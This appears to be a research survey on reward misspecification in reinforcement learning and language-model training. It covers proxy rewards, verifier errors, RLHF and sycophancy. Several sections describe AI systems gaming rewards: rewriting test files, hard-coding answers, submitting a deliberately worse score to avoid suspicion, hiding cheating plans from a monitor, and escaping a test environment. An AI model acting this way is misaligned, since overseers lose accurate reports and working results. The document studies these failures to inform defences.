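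The clearest example is a highway with a slip road. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, and the agent controls some of the cars that want to merge. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If everyone slows to 25 metres per second to let it in, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped while the others drive at 30, the average is 27.3, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

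Of the five cases, the three in traffic are more convincing examples of exploits, in the ordinary sense, than the diabetes and COVID-19 cases. For the diabetic patient, the proxy was a medical measure of risk and the "true" reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, which might matter to a patient with little money. Larger networks scored worse on the true reward because they gave more insulin, though they also reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward dropped because it included a political cost that the proxy left out.

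The designers usually could not have spotted the bad proxies by checking whether they correlated with the true reward. Except in the merging example, the correlation was positive, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions, state by state, with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one proxy, where guessing would score 50%. *Correlated Proxies*, which reused three of the environments, helps explain why. In the insulin simulation, a policy can choose actions much like a trusted policy's and still hack its reward. Comparing how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action reveals the hacking better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used the same three environments to test training against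 worst-case rewards. In the pandemic simulation, two of its methods gave no weight to political cost, the concern missing from the proxy.

The networks of 2022 were small and learned from the reward alone. Evidence from language models is mixed on whether greater capability makes hacking worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one environment, hacking became visible only above a certain model size. Its hacking measure was 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests, though no model closed the gap completely.

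These results are compatible because a larger network in Pan and colleagues' experiments could use its extra capacity only to raise the proxy, while a stronger language model can also work out from the task description what its author meant. But prior ability doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which put language models into small grid worlds, attributes the hacking to the models' initial competence, which led them to settle on a strategy that earned high reward locally before they discovered the safe one.

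### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Each reward so far was badly written, and a better one was conceivable. Abel and colleagues ask whether a suitable reward always exists. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

One of their counterexamples is a robot in a grid that should always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all others. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot may start in any square. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square. A robot that zigzags between them takes a best action at every step, so it gets just as much reward.

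Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no matching reward. Sets were harder to express with a reward when their policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm, based on linear programming, that in polynomial time finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

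The limit depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the robot's previous direction, a reward of 1 for each repeated direction solves the problem and is Markov. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple construction of this kind resolves one of the counterexamples. But it enlarges the state space, which may become far too large to learn in when a task depends on a long history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task that face this limit: tasks that balance several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

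None of this explains the flaw in the CoastRunners reward, because a reward for crossing the finish line would have been a valid Markov reward. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result is closer to designers' everyday difficulties, because a designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may be unable to write a reward that is right everywhere.

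### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it on a map with grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered and the written reward doesn't penalise.

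Their method assumes that the designer probably wrote a reward that works well in the training environment. The probability of writing a proxy reward, given some true reward, is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over true rewards.

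Suppose the true reward either penalises crossing lava by 10 or doesn't penalise it at all. The training map has no lava, so the robot's behaviour there is equally good under both candidates. The written reward therefore gives no reason to prefer either, and if they started out equally likely, they stay so. Now suppose that crossing the lava shortens the route by five steps, each with a penalty of 1. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. One that plans for the worse candidate goes round, because the possible penalty of 10 is larger than the 5 it would avoid by crossing. The robot isn't similarly uncertain about grass, because the training map contained grass and the designer's penalty for it affected the route.

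In grid-world tests, agents that combined this inference with risk-averse planning did much better than agents that took the reward literally. However, the robot would also avoid unfamiliar ground that was harmless. The central assumption also fails for CoastRunners, where the reward produced bad behaviour on the training course, so an agent using this method would treat the circling as evidence of what its designers wanted.

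### Reward code written by language models

In practice, people mostly write dense rewards by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said that the rewards they designed were suboptimal. Eureka hands the work to a language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments:

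1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores it with a fitness function, such as the success rate.
3. The model receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each term of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
4. After five rounds, the system keeps the best reward it has found. It repeats the whole search five times, which makes 400 candidates per task.

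The revisions can be substantial. For example, the first draft of a reward for rotating an object with a robot hand added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away. A later version replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The experts were researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka had the advantage of selecting its candidates with the same fitness function used for the comparison. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a system that relies more on people, Text2Reward, which revises its reward programs in response to human feedback and matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

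The search is slow because each candidate requires a full training run, which can take hours. Li and colleagues found that one earlier method wasted much of this effort: over seven tasks, 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. In their own system, a language-model agent can consult the complete record, including failed candidates and error messages, and keeps notes on what to try next, but it cannot alter the scores or run the evaluator. With 128 candidates per task, its rewards achieved a 91.8% success rate on the ten hand-manipulation tasks, against 79.2% for Eureka with the same language model and budget. The advantage was largest in controlling a power grid, where most rival methods completed no test scenarios. On traffic signals, where feedback arrives at every step, all the methods performed almost equally. The approach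 needs a capable model, and a weaker one without reasoning achieved almost nothing.

In all these systems, a person still chooses the fitness function. If that person had chosen the CoastRunners score, the search would have favoured reward programs that taught the boat to circle. Even a sensible fitness function may not measure how a policy reaches its goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, which receives only text, cannot detect when a policy scores well through unnatural movements.

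Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on automatically written rewards often reach the final goal while following the instructions poorly. In their system, a model that can interpret images watches the policy's attempts, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained this way followed the instructions much more closely than those trained with rival methods, with similar success rates. The finished reward is still a fixed program that anyone can read, but its quality depends on a learned model's judgement of good behaviour.

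## How far can rewards checked by a program be trusted when training language models?

A language model trained on mathematics or programming already solves some problems, and a program can check which ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of that check as a sparse fixed reward. Because the model already succeeds some of the time, it rarely needs the shaped rewards used to train a robot hand.

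### From an answer key to a reward

Take the question "What is the probability of at least one six when you roll two dice?", to which the answer is 11/36. One round of training on it runs as follows:

1. The prompt asks the model to reason for as long as it likes and to put its final answer in a box.
2. The policy writes a group of responses, say eight.
3. The verifier extracts the boxed answer from each response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with 11/36. It ignores the reasoning.
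4. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The training method, often GRPO, then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable.

For a coding task, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. The code usually gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every test. An agent working on a whole software project may open files, edit them and run commands for a long time before the tests run, so it can access much more than the function it has to write.

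Damani and colleagues define the reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to a reference solution and 0 if it isn't. The designer decides what counts as equivalent, such as giving the same number or the same test results. Nothing else affects the reward, so a patch that changes one line and a patch that rewrites the program get the same reward if their test results are the same.

RLVR became widely known in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek. Their first model, R1-Zero, learned from two rules that rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning between the required tags. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. They didn't use a neural reward model because the policy might hack it during large-scale training, and because retraining it would take extra computing power and complicate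 the process. They later used reward models to make the final R1 model helpful and harmless in general conversation, where they had no rule to apply.

A rule is harder to fool than a neural network in some ways. But a rule-based verifier can still reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and sometimes the model being trained can alter the verifier.

### Right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

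A strict checker may reject "0.3056" or "about 30.6%" as an answer to the dice question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured such errors in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025). On several mathematics datasets, rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones on average, mostly because of unexpected formats. The problem grew as the policy became stronger.

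Verifier errors do limited harm if they are random. Suppose the verifier rejects a right answer with probability n and accepts a wrong one with probability f. A right answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f, so training still favours right answers as long as 1 − n is larger than f. The harm is greatest on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in eight, a group of eight responses contains no right answer 34% of the time. If the verifier rejects 14% of right answers, 40% of the groups earn no reward, and the policy learns nothing from them.

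In practice, a checker's errors tend to follow a pattern that the model can learn. If the checker rejects decimals, the model learns to write fractions, which hardly matters, but if it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer.

Many developers use a language model to compare the response with the answer key, since it can recognise that 30.6% and 11/36 are nearly the same. This is a learned reward with access to the answer. Huang and colleagues found such verifiers more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of responses, but easier to hack in training, where the reward rose without a matching rise in accuracy. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave model-based verifiers responses that contained no answer, only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". The verifiers accepted up to 80% of them. Adding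 such responses to a verifier's training data, labelled as wrong, made it much more robust. Calling the model only when the rules reject an answer saves computing power, but these responses can still fool the model, because the rules reject them and pass them on.

Unit tests are more likely than answer keys to accept wrong work, because they try only a few inputs. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python problems, to about 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 29%, because many solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

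Some of the accepted solutions are exploits. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examines GSO, a benchmark in which models must make existing software run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, such as storing the results of earlier calls, tuning the code to the test inputs or deleting features to save time. Hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests accepted about three hacks in five.

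Hidden tests are an obvious defence against hard-coded test answers, but they are less useful for detecting which models cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to hard-code test answers or edit the test files, and compared several ways of detecting this. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally, partly because an honest solution with a bug may also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

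Tests can also be too strict. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The developers flagged 61% for tests that might fail a valid solution and 38% for vague descriptions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Repairing or removing faulty tasks matters more in training than in evaluation. If a test fails every valid solution, only a trick can earn reward, so each trick that works receives a large advantage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier routes are blocked.

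### Gains from rewards that are wrong

Shao, Li and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a rise in test scores after RLVR doesn't prove that the reward was good. They trained Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
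| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward that carried no information produced almost three quarters of the gain from the correct one. To explain this, the researchers point out that this model already often reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, and that these responses were more accurate than its others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%.

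Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits even though, on average, they favour no response over another. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently and tends to reinforce what the model already does often, so the effect came from the optimiser rather than from any information in the reward.

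The same spurious rewards brought little or no benefit to models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked the useful habit. Memorization may be a simpler explanation for some of the Qwen results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest of the text exactly in more than half the cases, so it had probably seen the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved its performance.

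An answer key can still be useful. But a gain on one model family and one old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward works, unless someone has repeated the training with a random reward and tested both models on fresh problems.

### When the model can edit the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task in which cheating is possible and easy to measure. The task uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3 and 7 can reach 13 with 2 × 3 + 7.

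The model receives two Python files. The solution file contains the numbers, the target and an empty space for the expression. The test file contains a function that checks whether the expression reaches the target and uses the numbers properly. The model returns both files, which gives it three options:

- It can fill in a correct expression.
- It can change the numbers or the target in the solution file to suit an easy expression.
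- It can rewrite the function in the test file so that it always returns True.

All three earn a proxy reward of 1, because the proxy is whatever the returned test file reports. The true reward, which training never uses, checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack, so hacks can be identified without judging the model's intentions.

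Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The results were different when the researchers first trained the models on solutions written by a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini, as developers often do. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned tests, but about 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

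Those 190 or so examples were enough to make several resistant models hack. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of problems when it gave its most probable response. It almost always rewrote the test file, whereas a smaller model that had learned to hack without examples changed the target. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate experiment, however, one of those two reached about 80% when hacks made up 5% or more of its examples.

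The cheating spread to HumanEval problems, where it mostly consisted of hard-coding the visible test answers. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. These figures rely on the judgments of a language-model monitor, which showed only moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

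Other researchers have had trouble producing the effect. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit led to hacking less easily than expected. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to another, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do so much more readily.

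Reward hacking also occurs in mathematics, even when the model cannot edit the verifier. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained an exploitable shortcut. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The model's true score, measured without the shortcut, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. A small KL penalty did not prevent this decline. Restricting each update to directions in parameter space taken from a short period of clean supervised training kept the score above 0.5, though this is a preliminary study of one small model.

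### Removing the opportunity or punishing the act

The simplest remedy for Countdown-Code is to discard the model's test file and run the original one on the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping verifiers read-only and separate from the files the model may change. When that isn't possible, developers can use prompts, penalties or cleaner data instead. Khalifa and colleagues compared these options on their most susceptible model.

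| Remedy | What happened to hacking | What happened to honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the examples before training | Stayed near zero | Reached about 78%, the best result |
| Penalise detected hacks | Fell below 20%, faster with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Forbid test changes in the prompt | Fell below 20% quickly | Settled near 40% with mild wording, fell to zero with strict wording |
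| Ask for hacks in training, then drop the request | Nearly disappeared once the request was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The reward was 1 for a real solution, 1 − p for a hack and 0 for a failed test, with the penalty p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than an honest failure. A penalty above 1 would reverse that order. When a hack is the only response in its group to earn any reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. But if half the group solves the problem honestly and half hacks it, each hack gets an advantage of −1. A penalty below 1 therefore works only when the model can already find some honest solutions.

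In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals reveals every hack. Monitors of longer and messier tasks miss some, and Baum (2026) analyses the consequences in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Suppose an agent completes a mission 30% of the time if it obeys a safety rule and 90% of the time if it doesn't, and receives a reward of 1 for each success. A monitor detects a fifth of the violations and deducts 2 each time. The average reward is 0.3 for obeying and 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 for violating, so training favours violation. The deduction would have to exceed 3 to reverse this, or 6 if the agent learned to halve its chance of getting caught.

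Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. A 2025 experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gives some support for this. A model that cheated on coding tasks often stated its plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such statements, it learned to leave them out and still cheated at a high rate. Using a monitor to find bad tasks and repair them avoids this pressure, since the model gains nothing by hiding its plans.

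### Cheating in frontier models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) showed that the problem extends beyond small experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen models from several developers exploit bugs in its scoring code or subvert the set-up of a task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. When asked, the models showed that they knew users did not want this behaviour, and disavowed it, so ignorance did not explain the exploits.

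By 2026, models sometimes cheated in elaborate ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

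The latest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. The table combines the tracker's rates for the newest models with others published by InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

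| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to high rates of cheating, since all these developers use it heavily. The spread doesn't show which training methods made the difference.

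Low cheating rates also call for caution, because they depend on the scenarios and on whether the model recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and explicitly tentative study, found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks from Gray Swan's scenarios, which had not separated the two models. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). A model that behaves better when told it is being tested may also behave better when it works that out for itself.

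Detection can also miss cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search the complete record of each run for actions outside the rules, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A closer audit can find much more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity challenges, where earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

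Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. A prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still achieved some of their successes by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, a route the benchmark's designers could have blocked.

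### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that games unit tests is a nuisance to programmers. The more serious worry is that rewarding it for cheating also changes how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025):

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or through the prompt.
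2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that were open to these exploits.
3. During training, they tested it for misbehaviour unrelated to passing the tests.

The model learned to cheat, and its misalignment scores rose on every evaluation at about the time that cheating became common. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half its responses about pretending to be aligned. The misalignment scores did not rise in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalized hacking, so the environments alone did not cause the increase.

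Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment*, this reduced the final misalignment by about 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

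A plausible explanation is that rewarding cheating reinforces a tendency to defy instructions when the prompt forbids cheating, but not when the prompt permits it, because the model is then complying. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude. The technique limits the wider damage from cheating but doesn't repair the reward. A model that spends its training on exploits still learns less about the task, which is consistent with the early loss of honest performance in Countdown-Code.

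The study does not show how often ordinary training would produce the same result, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose environments in which it would work. Later work supports the general finding. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment without reinforcement learning, in which models learned from examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. However, all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which makes transfer between them easier.

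In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a model they trained until it hacked rewards extensively. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which they consider good reason to suspect reward hacking as a cause of such incidents. They also warn that cheating is very hard to eliminate from large training runs. They advise searching environments for exploits, monitoring training transcripts, and using inoculation prompting against any exploits these measures miss.

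### Working for the grader

Cheating could spread because the model learns to do whatever it believes the grader will reward, which is more general than a set of tricks. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking, and their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit is hacking its reward without thinking about a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

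This makes reward-seeking hard to observe, because a model that serves the grader and one that serves its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes:

1. They write a large set of fictional documents, such as news articles and papers, according to which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another.
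2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The reversed documents matter because a single set might make the model use one style more just by mentioning it. Stating the preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might respond as if it were being tested.

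The method was applied to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

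| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and much less honest when it expected the opposite. It would have scored very well on an honesty test that it recognised as a test.

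To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap was 86 points for one based on GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from a run without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that the public used. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. The documents also had side effects. Both copies of the early model broke fewer promises than the model had before the fine-tuning, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

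Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking will be hard to train away, because punishing a reward-seeking model for a broken promise may teach it only that this grader checks promises. Baum expects a similar problem with safety training, since a model that can tell safety training from training on tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. An internal monitor at Anthropic detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

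## How is a reward learned from human judgements, and what does it get wrong?

Most requests to a chatbot come with no answer key or tests, but people can still pick the better of, say, two letters of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward:

1. People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.
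3. They freeze the reward model.
4. They train the policy to raise the reward model's score, usually with a KL penalty.

The reward model takes the raters' place because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

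e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the first should win 73% of the time. The difference between two chess players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first response and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Training widens the gap between the two scores after a pick of the first response and narrows it after a pick of the second. The size of the gradient on the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The two effects cancel out when 73% of raters pick the first response.

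Only differences between scores affect the loss, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data as well as scores of 2 and 1. Developers therefore choose the zero point themselves, for instance by setting the average score of human-written answers to 0. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the reward model could also add 5 to the scores of all responses to just one prompt without changing the loss. So a response to one prompt can score higher than a response to another without being better. GRPO removes these offsets by subtracting the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

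The gap between two responses' learned rewards reflects how consistently raters prefer one to the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters prefer the response without a glaring typo, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% prefer the response without a subtle medical error, because the others miss it, the gap is 0.4.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of clips. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred, called them equal or declined to compare them. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true rewards. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons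 easier to make consistently.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no ready-made reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flips were much less elegant.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had learned correctly that raters approved of such clips, but the raters were wrong about what the clips showed. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

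*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a wide range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly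 their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

### Raters who are mistaken or swayed

Language models trained on human judgements can fail in the same way as the robot hand. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to hard reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF didn't make the model better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The model had learned to produce what hurried readers approve of, although nobody had trained it to deceive them.

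Raters can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to choose responses that match the user's views. A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic.

Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong tendency in the policy. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over a franker one 55% of the time, so the reward model scores the agreeable answer 0.2 higher. If the reference policy writes both kinds equally often, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective writes the agreeable answer 55% of the time when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. This share rises to 88% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.05.

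On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it, but they may not find out until much later whether it was good advice.

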